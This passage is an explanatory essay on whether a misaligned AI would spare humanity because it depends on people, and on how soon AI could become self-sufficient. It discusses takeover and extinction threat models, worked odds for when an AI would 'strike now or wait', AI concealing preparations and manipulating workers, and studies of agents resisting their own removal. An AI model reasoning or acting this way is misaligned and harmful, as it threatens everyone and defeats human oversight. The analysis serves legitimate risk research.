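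Shulman has a point, since someone who wants to see their children grow up would find a 50 percent chance of death very different from near certainty. Survivors wouldn't necessarily be poor, either. He thinks an AI could let people keep advanced technology and live beyond the solar system while giving up little itself. Greenblatt says that a patient AI would lose a negligible amount by giving humanity a whole star, compared with what it would lose from the initial delay. A star like the Sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much energy as the world now uses. But people would keep the star only as long as the AI wanted them to have it. They couldn't defend it if the AI's concern faded, or overrule the AI if it decided how they should live there.

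## Dependence: the argument that killing humanity would be suicide for the AI

An AI that cares nothing for people may still need them. People run the power stations and chip factories that its data centres depend on, and people repair the equipment when it breaks. If everyone died tomorrow, the AI would soon stop working. Many people therefore expect a superintelligence to keep humanity alive out of self-interest.

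The most careful version of this argument is *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) The post answers Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. It replies that people could lose such a conflict without the AI winning it. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

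1. AI runs on electricity, chips and repairs, and people supply all of them.
2. If the AI killed everyone, these supplies would stop, and so would the AI.
3. An AI with long-term goals has to keep working to achieve them.
4. So an AI with long-term goals will not kill everyone.

Chips would be especially hard to replace. AI Impacts estimates that those in data centres last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, and only a few companies can do each step. Much of what their engineers know isn't written down. They learned it by working beside people who already knew it, and other organisations have struggled to copy them. When the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan and still postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers.

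All this is plausible for today's AI, but the conclusion holds only while AI needs people to provide its power, chips and repairs. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra explains that a self-sufficient AI is one that could maintain and copy itself after every human had died. Forecasters disagree about how soon such an AI will exist. AI Impacts accepts that AI could become self-sufficient, but argues that an AI that killed everyone before securing its supplies would be risking its own survival.

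The AI wouldn't have to be self-sufficient when it struck, as long as it became so before its stocks ran out. One reader of the post suggested that enough automated industry might give it years to learn the rest. With no human customers to serve, it could also stretch its supply of chips by running a tenth of the world's stock and storing the others as spares. If the spares barely aged and each working chip lasted six years, the stock would last about sixty. The power supply would probably fail much sooner, unless the AI had robots to maintain it. Another reader complained that the post never considers how the AI would try to solve these problems, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce them.

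### Learning to live without people

A superintelligence might work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts replies that an AI couldn't be confident in skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as human ones would help, but most people have such hands and still find a skilled trade hard to learn. An AI that killed everyone first would find out only afterwards whether its ideas about chipmaking were right.

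The AI could practise beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks people would be much more likely to notice this than to notice it lying about its goals. A chip factory or a private power grid is hard to hide. This is probably the post's best point, because it means some of the AI's preparations would have to happen where people could see them and object.

People might not object to an AI becoming less dependent on them. Companies would love to own chip factories and power stations that need no staff, and they would pay an AI to design them. The AI could reduce its dependence openly, one factory at a time, while making its owners rich. A commenter on *The AI apocalypse myth*, a blunter statement of the suicide argument, pointed out that Uber tried to develop driverless cars while it still needed human drivers, and the drivers kept working for it.

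AI Impacts notes that people might even ask an AI to prove it could recreate itself, for example by designing space probes that reproduce, and calls this request obviously dangerous. A commenter on a similar post, *One does not simply replace the humans*, imagined the AI making the offer instead. It would describe itself as friendly and send blueprints for robots that could copy themselves and make Mars habitable, but an unfriendly AI could send the same message.

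So being able to see these rehearsals would protect people only if they were willing to turn down useful automation. A complete supply chain from mine to finished chip with no human workers would be alarming, but by the time an AI automated the last step, most of the chain would have been running that way for years as ordinary business.

The AI might also use the people who already have the skills until it had learned from them. AI Impacts doubts that it could enslave or persuade all of them, since they live in many countries and would be much harder to win over than a small, hand-picked group. But most of these people already do the work for money and don't need to share their employer's goals. *One does not simply replace the humans* makes the same point in arguing for cooperation. It says an AI could offer people money or a cause to believe in, and they would maintain and defend its machines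 in return. The AI wouldn't have to persuade them to do anything unusual until it was ready to manage without them.

### Self-preservation on humanity's side

The suicide argument relies on instrumental convergence, the same idea its opponents use to argue that a superintelligence would be dangerous. If Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay switched on, it has the same reason to keep alive the electricians who maintain its power supply. This reason restrains a superintelligence for as long as it needs people.

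*Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* applies this argument to an AI whose only goal is to learn and grow, and concludes that it would treat human survival as a subgoal. For its own benefit, the AI might step in to stop nuclear proliferation or risky research on viruses, and might ignore privacy laws that got in its way. Hull (2026) presents the same idea in *I'm sorry, Dave*, a newspaper column written as a letter from the world's AIs, who promise to sabotage nuclear weapons and fossil-fuel projects because "without Humanity, AI dies".

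*The AI apocalypse myth* goes further and treats AI and humanity as symbiotic. It compares AI exterminating people to humans eradicating the mitochondria that supply their cells with energy. "Only suicidal AIs would go down this path", it says, and they would have to fight most other AIs as well as all of humanity. But people keep their mitochondria because nobody can build a replacement, whereas many engineers are trying to build replacements for human workers. One commenter identified the general mistake as assuming that whatever supports AI today is necessary to it.

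After some argument, the post's author agreed that AIs would eventually stop needing humans, much as a child becomes independent of its parents. The author still thought it absurd to expect the child to murder them. That may be right, but the argument now relies on the hope that AI will care about its makers rather than on its need for electricity.

Other AIs might protect people in the meantime. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI with the goal of saving humans is just as likely as one with the goal of killing them. A commenter agreed, but was more worried about an AI that would kill people as a means to another goal. AIs that protected people only out of need would also have no reason to continue once they could all survive without humans.

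Bengio and colleagues think that an AI with a strong drive to preserve itself might rationally try to end its dependence on people, because anyone it depends on may be able to switch it off. A deal that benefited both sides would probably last only until the AI could take over. Similarly, two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each knows that attacking would bring its own destruction, but that peace becomes unstable if one of them finds a reliable way to destroy the other and survive.

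Bengio and colleagues think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator that would die out if it killed all its prey. Predators live differently from their prey, whereas companies design AI to do what people do. An invader that takes over another species' way of life can survive without that species.

Today's AI agents also don't consistently act to preserve themselves. *SurvAIval* (2026) found that when agents resisted changes such as their own removal, they cited their own fate in 37 percent of cases, their task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs. It resisted in 54 percent when the memory also held a free clinic's notes that existed nowhere else.

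An agent that mainly wants to protect its task might accept its own destruction if that helped the task, so the prospect of dying along with humanity might not stop it from killing people. But if it protects a clinic's notes because patients depend on them, that gives it a better reason to spare people than its need for electricity does. The tests used ordinary agents, and a superintelligence might have quite different motives, but the results suggest that "AI wants to survive" is too simple a premise to support the whole argument.

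### Lovelock's ecological version

The English scientist James Lovelock thought intelligent machines would need the whole living world. In the 1970s he and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things, air, sea and rock act together as a system that keeps Earth habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that existing AI would give rise to "cyborgs", by which he meant electronic life that designs and builds itself. He expected them to become millions of times more intelligent than people.

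*Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (Lovelock, 2020), an extract from the book, argues that cyborgs will need humans and the rest of organic life to help keep the planet cool, and that "Gaia will keep the peace". According to Powell's interview, *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures much above 50°C, so both would have an interest in stopping the planet from overheating.

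The weak point is humanity's part in this, since plants and ocean plankton take carbon dioxide out of the air while people add it. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* thought that wiping out humanity would be an easier solution to climate change than persuading people to cooperate. Emissions would stop, and fields would turn back into forest. A cyborg that needed a cool planet might therefore get rid of people and preserve the forests.

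Lovelock answered this in BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, saying that people contribute to the system more through their intelligence than through their metabolism. But if Earth needed intelligent beings to manage its climate, cyborgs millions of times cleverer than humans would hardly need human help.

He set limits on the argument himself. He wrote that the machines will need organic life "initially at least", and told BBC Science Focus that they would probably want to keep things as they are "for a fair time". He also thought they could cool the planet with mirrors. Roughly cancelling the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would require blocking about 2 percent of sunlight, which would take about 2.5 million square kilometres of mirrors in space, slightly less than the area of Argentina. That is far beyond present-day industry, but it would be a small project for an AI that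 could surround the Sun with collectors.

The cyborgs would also have plenty of time. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, but Lovelock expected life to withstand the heat for several hundred million years. He also expected cyborgs to think roughly 10,000 times as fast as people, so a century would give them the equivalent of a million years to design their mirrors.

Lovelock expected the cyborgs to eventually stop needing the living world. Since they wouldn't need oxygen or water, they might replace plants with silicon versions that generate electricity, or trees that grow batteries instead of fruit. The oxygen would dwindle and the sky would turn brown. He wrote that "organic Gaia will probably die", and imagined that the cyborgs would grieve for humans no more than people grieve for their ancestor species.

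Lovelock could call this view optimistic because he cared about intelligence continuing in some form, and hoped only for a "peaceful retirement" for humans while the new beings took over. He also suggested that cyborgs might exhibit live humans, much as Londoners look at plants in Kew Gardens. The cyborgs would then be keeping a few people alive out of curiosity, after they no longer had any climate-related reason to do so.

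### Strike now or wait

Dependence gives an AI a reason to delay an attack, but whether it waits depends on what might happen to it in the meantime. In an essay on when AIs would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best plan for going rogue with its best peaceful option. He considers how likely the rogue plan is to succeed, how much the AI wants what it would gain, how much it objects to the means, and how much it minds failing.

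He gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, but with a 50% chance of failing or getting caught. If she succeeded, she would have to give up her normal life and go on the run. She might stay honest because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, or is afraid of prison.

For an AI with no scruples and no liking for its job, the decision is simpler. Suppose it cares only about surviving to pursue its goals, and has a 30 percent chance of keeping itself running if it kills everyone today. If it waits until it has its own robots and factories, that chance rises to 95 percent. There is also a 10 percent chance that people will replace it while it waits. Waiting then gives it a

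0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 percent

chance of surviving, so it waits, and strikes later.

Now suppose it has an 80 percent chance of being replaced while it waits. Waiting gives it only a 0.20 × 0.95 = 19 percent chance, so it strikes now, even though it will probably destroy itself as well. With these figures, the two options are equally good when the chance of replacement is about 68 percent.

The risk of being replaced adds up quickly over several years. If the AI needed ten years to prepare, a chance of replacement of about 11 percent a year would be enough to make striking now the better choice for it. AI companies often replace their leading models within a year or two. If the AI did strike now, it would kill everyone even in the 70 percent of cases where it couldn't keep itself running and then died too.

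Replacement may not be a total loss for the AI, though. Its successor might share some of its goals, or people might keep pursuing some of them. If being replaced still got the AI a share *s* of what it wanted, waiting would be worth 0.19 + 0.80 × *s*. Even with an 80 percent chance of replacement, it should wait if *s* is more than about 14 percent. An AI would be desperate enough not to wait only if it had goals that hardly anyone else would pursue.

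Bengio and colleagues also worry that an AI facing replacement might act even if it wasn't confident of success. They suggest that developers could use this to catch a dangerous AI by making it believe it was about to be replaced and seeing whether it tried to escape. They add that such experiments would need great care and an isolated computer system, because provoking a real escape attempt could go badly wrong.

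An AI with little to fear from replacement could wait a very long time. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from a 2026 book, Gregory Stock imagines an AI that waits a hundred years while people automate their factories, hand over their transport and forget how to live without technology. One day it switches itself off everywhere. Within months, 95 percent of people are dead. Few of them attacked the machines, because they didn't know what had happened. The AI then restarts, with nearly everything intact, and hunts down the survivors.

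Stock doesn't believe that AI will doom humanity, and tells the story to test whether such an ending is plausible. The story leaves out a lot, including whether a world full of unattended machines would restart so easily. But a patient AI could easily accept a hundred-year wait, because the expansion of the universe would put only about one part in 55 million of the resources it could otherwise have had out of reach in that time.

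An AI that can live without people doesn't necessarily gain by killing them. In the example, the AI still has a 5 percent chance of dying if it attacks when it is ready. But leaving people alone may be risky too. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that they will disable it or build a dangerous rival, the combined risk passes 5 percent in a little over five years. An AI that could make people harmless without killing them would not need to take either risk. So once the AI no longer needs people, their survival depends on the motives discussed earlier, such as slight concern.

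### AIs the threat wouldn't stop

A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a program that someone set up in 2023 with instructions to destroy humanity. The successor plays the role of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It seizes a large part of the world's computing, communications and electricity, with terrible results for people. Later it needs maintenance and tries to call the right engineers, but nobody answers and the phones don't work. Eventually the AI fails too. The commenter compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war.

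An AI like that would have to be able to do enormous damage but unable to see that it was ruining itself. This combination seems possible, since AI can be far better than people at some things and strangely bad at others. A superintelligence would be much less likely to overlook where its electricity comes from. The danger is therefore greater from an AI that falls short of superintelligence, which means the danger might come sooner.

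A more sensible AI might understand the danger and still misjudge its chances. Suppose many AIs independently estimate their chance of surviving alone. The true figure is 30 percent, and their estimates follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The most optimistic of five AIs would, on average, put its chance at about 53 percent. The most optimistic of 500 would put it at about 91 percent, higher than the 85.5 percent it could get by waiting, so it would strike first even if nearly all the others had made sensible estimates.

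*Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* includes a reply expressing doubt that overconfidence will have a strong effect, because developers tend to weed out AIs that misjudge their own abilities. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake, so 500 AIs might amount to only a handful of independent estimates. That would make a single overconfident outlier less likely, but if the shared estimate were wrong, every copy would be wrong.

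AIs could also ruin people gradually, without any AI choosing to. A commenter on *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* pointed out that humans know they depend on nature and still damage it for short-term gain. Peoples who treated nature more carefully often lost out to others who didn't. Competing AIs might likewise gradually harm a human population they all need to be healthy, because any AI that held back would fall behind.

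The suicide argument also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. If it has to finish a coding task in ten minutes, as in one of Carlsmith's examples, it gains nothing from having electricity next year. AI Impacts accepts that the argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, but replies that such an AI has less reason to gain power or kill everyone.

That is usually true, but some short-term goals are dangerous. If the carbon-cutting AI that Hinton imagined had to finish by the end of the year, it could kill everyone and wouldn't need the power grid afterwards. Impatience could have a similar effect. If the AI in the earlier example had to wait ten years for its 85.5 percent chance, and valued each year's results 11 percent less than those of the year before, it would do better to accept the 30 percent chance now.

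Some humans kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts admits that an intelligent AI might do the same. *One does not simply replace the humans* describes the worst case for its argument as an AI that wants to kill everyone and doesn't care whether it survives. Such an AI might still want to stay around for a while to check that nobody was left, but it wouldn't need chip factories for long.

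*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes building AI that gives its own survival no weight. In its example, a system has spent five years preserving and expanding human knowledge. An ordinary version would make itself look more indispensable than it is and hide information that would make it easier to replace. The proposed version would share that information and help a better successor take over.

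An AI that didn't mind being switched off would have much less reason to fight its makers, but it also wouldn't fear dying with them. Losing that fear seems to matter little for this particular AI, because it would still want the archive to last, and killing everyone who maintained the archive would be a poor way to achieve that. The proposal is more troubling for an AI whose goals didn't need anyone to carry on afterwards, though even that AI would have one less reason to kill the people who might switch it off.

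### How many people, and on what terms

Dependence protects at most as many people as the AI needs. In Hull's column, the AIs don't care if individuals suffer or die, as long as enough of humanity remains to keep them running. Suppose an AI needed 100 million people, a little over 1 percent of those alive today, to work its mines, farms, power stations and chip factories. The suicide argument would give it no reason to spare the rest.

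It would be hard for an AI to kill everyone else and keep the workers it needs. Chip engineers need food, hospitals and schools, and they would be unlikely to keep working for an AI that had just killed their families. The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* predicts that millions of people would fight back by destroying computers, networks and robots, while others hid in mountains and on islands to prepare for a long guerrilla war. It predicts that a superintelligence would foresee this and become "a cruel optimizer—not a perfect destroyer", ruling people instead of exterminating them.

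How the AI ruled humans would depend on what made them useful. *Instrumental Convergence and human extinction* offers farming as a hopeful example, because people feed and breed the animals they eat instead of hunting them to extinction. A commenter replied by pointing to battery hens, and to male chicks that go into a grinder soon after hatching because they will never lay eggs. Farm animals are the most numerous large animals on Earth, but hardly anyone would want to live as one. An AI that kept humans the way people keep livestock might breed them to be clever enough to repair it but not to fight it.

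Stock thinks an AI would not need such measures. People already work late into the night to build data centres, mine rare earths and make better chips, and they believe they are doing it for themselves. He imagines a fairly dim AI deciding that humans make cheap and willing servants. Forcing them to work, it reasons, would only start a revolt in which they might use their nuclear weapons, so its best plan is to let them keep thinking that AI serves them. As long as the AI needed them, people might live quite comfortably under its rule, and most might not notice that anything had changed.

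The AI would probably need people less as it improved. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page of their supplement, that people would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant or designing an experiment. In chess, a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. If the AI wanted a range of opinions, it could build other minds to provide them.

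Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that no longer needs human help, so their point doesn't refute the claim that an earlier AI would need people. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares humanity to bees, which pollinate crops and would be hard to replace. Farmers need only the pollination, so they would stop needing bees if a machine could do it more cheaply, even though bees clever enough to understand pollination might reasonably expect humans to keep them. Some economic models suggest that an AI might keep people for longer if it lived off what they produced, but it would still be keeping them for their output.

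## How long AI will need humans: the self-sufficiency debate

Two people who debated in 2026 how long AI will go on needing humans gave middle estimates of about ten years and about fifty.

### What an AI would have to do for itself

In January 2026 Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, set out the idea of self-sufficient AI in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She was tired of arguments over whether artificial general intelligence had already arrived, and wanted a milestone that would be harder to water down. AIs would count as self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely without people, so the definition covers the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain that industry. An AI that knew how to run every power station on Earth but had no way to operate them wouldn't qualify.

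Just to stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply, repair the data centres and replace whatever wore out. To multiply, they could at first make their code more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Eventually they would need to build more data centres and power stations and make new chips, which involves mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching circuits onto them.

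Growing for centuries would be harder still, because the AIs would have to find new materials when the old ones ran short, cope with their own heat and pollution, and protect the grid from solar storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what people know. But she also thinks a self-sufficient population might exist within five years, and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

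### Hands, elbows and lunch deliveries

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, debated the forecast with Cotra in Asterisk. He sees less than a 10 percent chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He wouldn't be surprised if AI became clever enough within a decade, so most of his disagreement with Cotra is about the physical world.

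Lee thinks robots' hands aren't good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can grip an object firmly without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, recalled the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they have no touch data to train a robot on. Others reply that self-driving cars make up for poor cameras with radar and lasers, and that robots could use similar substitutes for touch.

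Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are mostly useless because their software is bad. If so, better software could quite suddenly make existing robots useful. Lee partly agrees that hands aren't decisive. He said cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if there were enough of them, perhaps after people put bigger knobs on the machines the robots would operate.

He is more worried about wear. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, and it heals from cuts. A robot might have to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. Suppose an AI needed 30 million robots. Factories would have to replace 3 million a year if each robot lasted ten years, and all 30 million if each lasted one year. If each lasted a week and couldn't be repaired, factories would have to make about 1.6 billion a year, while the world's carmakers produce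 roughly 90 million vehicles. Durability therefore matters about as much as how many robots factories can make.

Lee's general pessimism comes from seeing robots fall short of his expectations. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, and the last 1 percent took far longer than anyone could have predicted from that figure.

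These are good reasons to distrust a forecast of smooth progress, but a lunch robot is a poor guide to a robot that makes AI chips. Lee himself notes that the lunch business has thin margins, and companies that can't get enough chips would pay far more than students buying lunch.

### How fast robots could multiply

Even if someone built an excellent robot tomorrow, factories would still have to make millions of copies. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. If that continued, output would reach about 75 million in 2031. They don't put much trust in this projection, because fast growth is easy from such a small base and most buyers so far want a robot for research or publicity.

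They also work out what would happen if robots became good enough at the end of 2027 to create almost unlimited demand. Building a factory takes six to nine months in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in their calculation needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the reducers each robot needs, although some companies have done precise work with simple grippers.

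Suppliers would respond, and Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. At 10 million a year, an AI could have tens of millions of robots a few years later, well within Cotra's ten years. The estimate also assumes that ordinary people manage the expansion, and it doesn't count robots that help build more robots. But it assumes the leap in ability that Lee doubts will come soon.

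Robot shipments have since grown about as fast as the old trend implied. The market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up 432 percent on a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). At that rate, shipments double roughly every five months. The six-month total also exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts, about 19,000 and 22,000, as well as a Chinese alliance's claim that China alone shipped more than 30,000. The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000 (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Morgan Stanley had already raised its forecast for China's full-year shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao,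 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. By that test, 2026 is evidence against his forecast. But he also wanted to see robots become cheaper and easier to repair, and shipment counts don't show whether a robot still works a year later. Manufacturers have started putting humanoids on trial factory lines, so better evidence should arrive fairly soon.

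### Chip plants without people

Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the plants running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know unwritten details, such as which setting keeps a particular machine from malfunctioning. AI Impacts also thought this kind of knowledge would protect people.

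Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work is profitable. She added that AIs may become good enough at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure the profits would be so large. He guessed that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip plant, and that people are there mainly to fix things. Replacing them would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Collier pointed to America's shortage of trained workers, which had delayed TSMC's Arizona factory. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make.

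By late 2026, Samsung had set up a robotics team to automate the work that Lee expected people to keep. Machines already carry wafers around its plants, but people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings, according to ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper. Samsung plans to choose partner companies by the end of the year, test their robots in 2027 and start using them in 2028. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that preventive maintenance will probably come first.

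Samsung also has a labor motive that neither Cotra nor Lee mentioned. Saleem (2026), in *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, ties the plan to a costly dispute over bonuses. TechNews also describes it as a way to stop strikes from disrupting the company. It adds that Samsung now shares live production data with its suppliers to prepare for AI-run plants. That data could include some of the knowledge that Lee thought machines would lack.

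Samsung is also reportedly working with its rivals SK Hynix and Micron on a common way to charge the mobile robots in their plants (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that Hyundai's robot maker, Boston Dynamics, is about to test its Atlas humanoid at a chip plant.

Because target dates often slip, robots that have yet to pass their tests are only weak evidence that Cotra is right about ten years, but they are better evidence about incentives. A company that doesn't want its workers to be able to stop production will build much the same factory as an AI that doesn't want people to be able to switch it off. AI's dependence on humans could therefore end without any AI plotting to end it.

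In her January post, Cotra predicted that AI companies, chipmakers and the firms that supply chipmaking equipment would race to automate themselves as soon as AI could do the work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can take over that part of the work itself.

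A better objection, from Collier, is that a chip depends on thousands of parts and materials from firms that have much less reason to automate. Even a plant with no staff will stop if nobody delivers a valve it needs. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will fill these gaps, much as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code at about the same time, without a specialised program for each. This is plausible, but her forecast then depends heavily on one kind of robot that doesn't yet work very well.

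### Skipping the robots

In a second scenario in Cotra's forecast, AI never needs humanoid robots with good hands. A superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and robots in a biology laboratory to make tiny machines that copy themselves. The AI's descendants might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which can reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

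Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a solution, but he thinks it could take decades, because self-healing materials might require a different sort of technology. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers build aeroplanes that outdo birds in many ways, but nobody is close to building an artificial bird that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a real one.

Neither of them has much evidence on this question. Living cells prove that self-copying machines are possible, but they don't show how quickly a superintelligence could design its own. If it could do so in a year or two, nearly everything above about elbows and reducers would be irrelevant. Cotra gives this possibility some weight, which partly explains why her forecast is so much shorter than Lee's.

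### People with earpieces

An AI could be close to self-sufficient and still need some people, so Cotra also wants to know how many it would need and what skills they would need. She asked Lee about an AI population that a thousand unskilled workers could sustain. The workers would wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do.

Lee agreed that something like this could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. *The Industrial Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, also expects such an arrangement to come early, because it requires cleverer AI but no new robots. It estimates that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.

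The earpieces remove the protection that rare skills provide. If only a few thousand people know how to keep a chip plant running, an AI has to keep those people alive and cooperative. An AI that has learned what they know can instead instruct anyone able to do the manual work.

A superintelligence might still need many human workers. Lee thinks it would need tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across the world. Someone has to climb the telephone pole, crawl under the floor to connect the cable, and be at the mine in Chile when a machine jams. A robot may do 99 percent of each job, but a person in Taiwan can't do the last 1 percent in Chile. Staffing a post day and night takes more than four people working forty hours a week, so ten million workers would cover about 2.4 million such posts, which doesn't seem excessive for all the world's mines, substations,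 ports and factories.

Cotra supposed that millions of robots might do most of the work, with only thousands of people helping. Lee didn't believe this, though he admitted he hadn't worked out the true figure. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of humans, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

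The number of people an AI needs also affects how easily it could take over. Tens of millions of people in many countries would be hard to control, but once the number falls to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI might manage with people it had coerced or with a small group who wanted it to win.

### Starting again from salvage

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI might need much less than any of this. He imagines that everyone on Earth dies at the same moment, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. Whenever the robots scavenge another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair each other.

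The robots could be basic. Students have built fingerless ones for about $20,000 that, under remote control, can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. Solar panels can last thirty years. Byrnes thinks chips can also last for decades, especially if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Houses on every street would contain usable chips, and data centres would hold vast numbers of them.

A critic objected to Byrnes that everything in his story depends on an industrial civilisation that would be falling apart. Power grids would fail within days and generators within weeks or months, and without electricity the AI couldn't build anything. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. Many home panels shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could rewire them with batteries and common parts. The critic then conceded that such an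 AI could rebuild the supply chains, "painfully and slowly".

Going from two robots to about 33 million takes 24 doublings. If the solar panels last thirty years, the robots must double in number roughly every fifteen months to reach that total before the original panels wear out. That would be quick for two fingerless robots picking through rubbish, but later generations could presumably work much faster, and the AI could replace worn-out panels with spares from other roofs.

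Byrnes also thinks the AI could get by with a much simpler chip industry than today's, which companies have designed to make chips cheaply. The most advanced plants use some of the most complicated machines ever built to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Machines that draw circuits with an electron beam are far easier to build and can make finer patterns, but they are very slow. If one took a hundred hours to draw a pattern that the standard machine prints in thirty seconds, the AI would need 12,000 of them to keep up. No company would pay for that, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with them.

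Byrnes's scenario depends most on how much hardware one clever AI needs. A chip that draws 700 watts needs about ten ordinary rooftop panels, allowing for nights and clouds, and two robots could probably set those up. If the AI needs a hundred such chips, the robots have to set up about a thousand panels, along with batteries and cooling, before the power runs out. The critic expected the first powerful AIs to need more computing than Byrnes supposes. Today's leading models do, but Byrnes has in mind a more brainlike kind of AI that nobody has built.

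If Byrnes is right, an AI could become able to survive alone as soon as it was intelligent enough, and robot shipments, chip plants and other economic indicators would give no warning. But he stipulated that everyone was already dead, to isolate the question of survival, and didn't claim that this was realistic. If some people were still alive, even a small group with hammers could destroy an AI that had two robots.

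### What killing everyone would take

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, has studied whether AI could drive humans extinct. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI would try. The main obstacle to extinction was survivors, as Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

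The team thinks that even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find them. It could also make the planet too hot to live on by secretly making a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases.

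Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to have extinction as an objective, control the weapons or factories involved, and be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because it would still have survivors to kill after society had started to collapse.

The fourth requirement somewhat strengthens the argument from dependence. An AI might manage for years without chip factories by using its stockpiled chips, but to hunt people in bunkers and on remote islands it would need working drones, fuel and communications from the start. The first requirement, that the AI have extinction as an objective, is doubtful, since an indifferent AI could kill everyone as a side effect of its industry.

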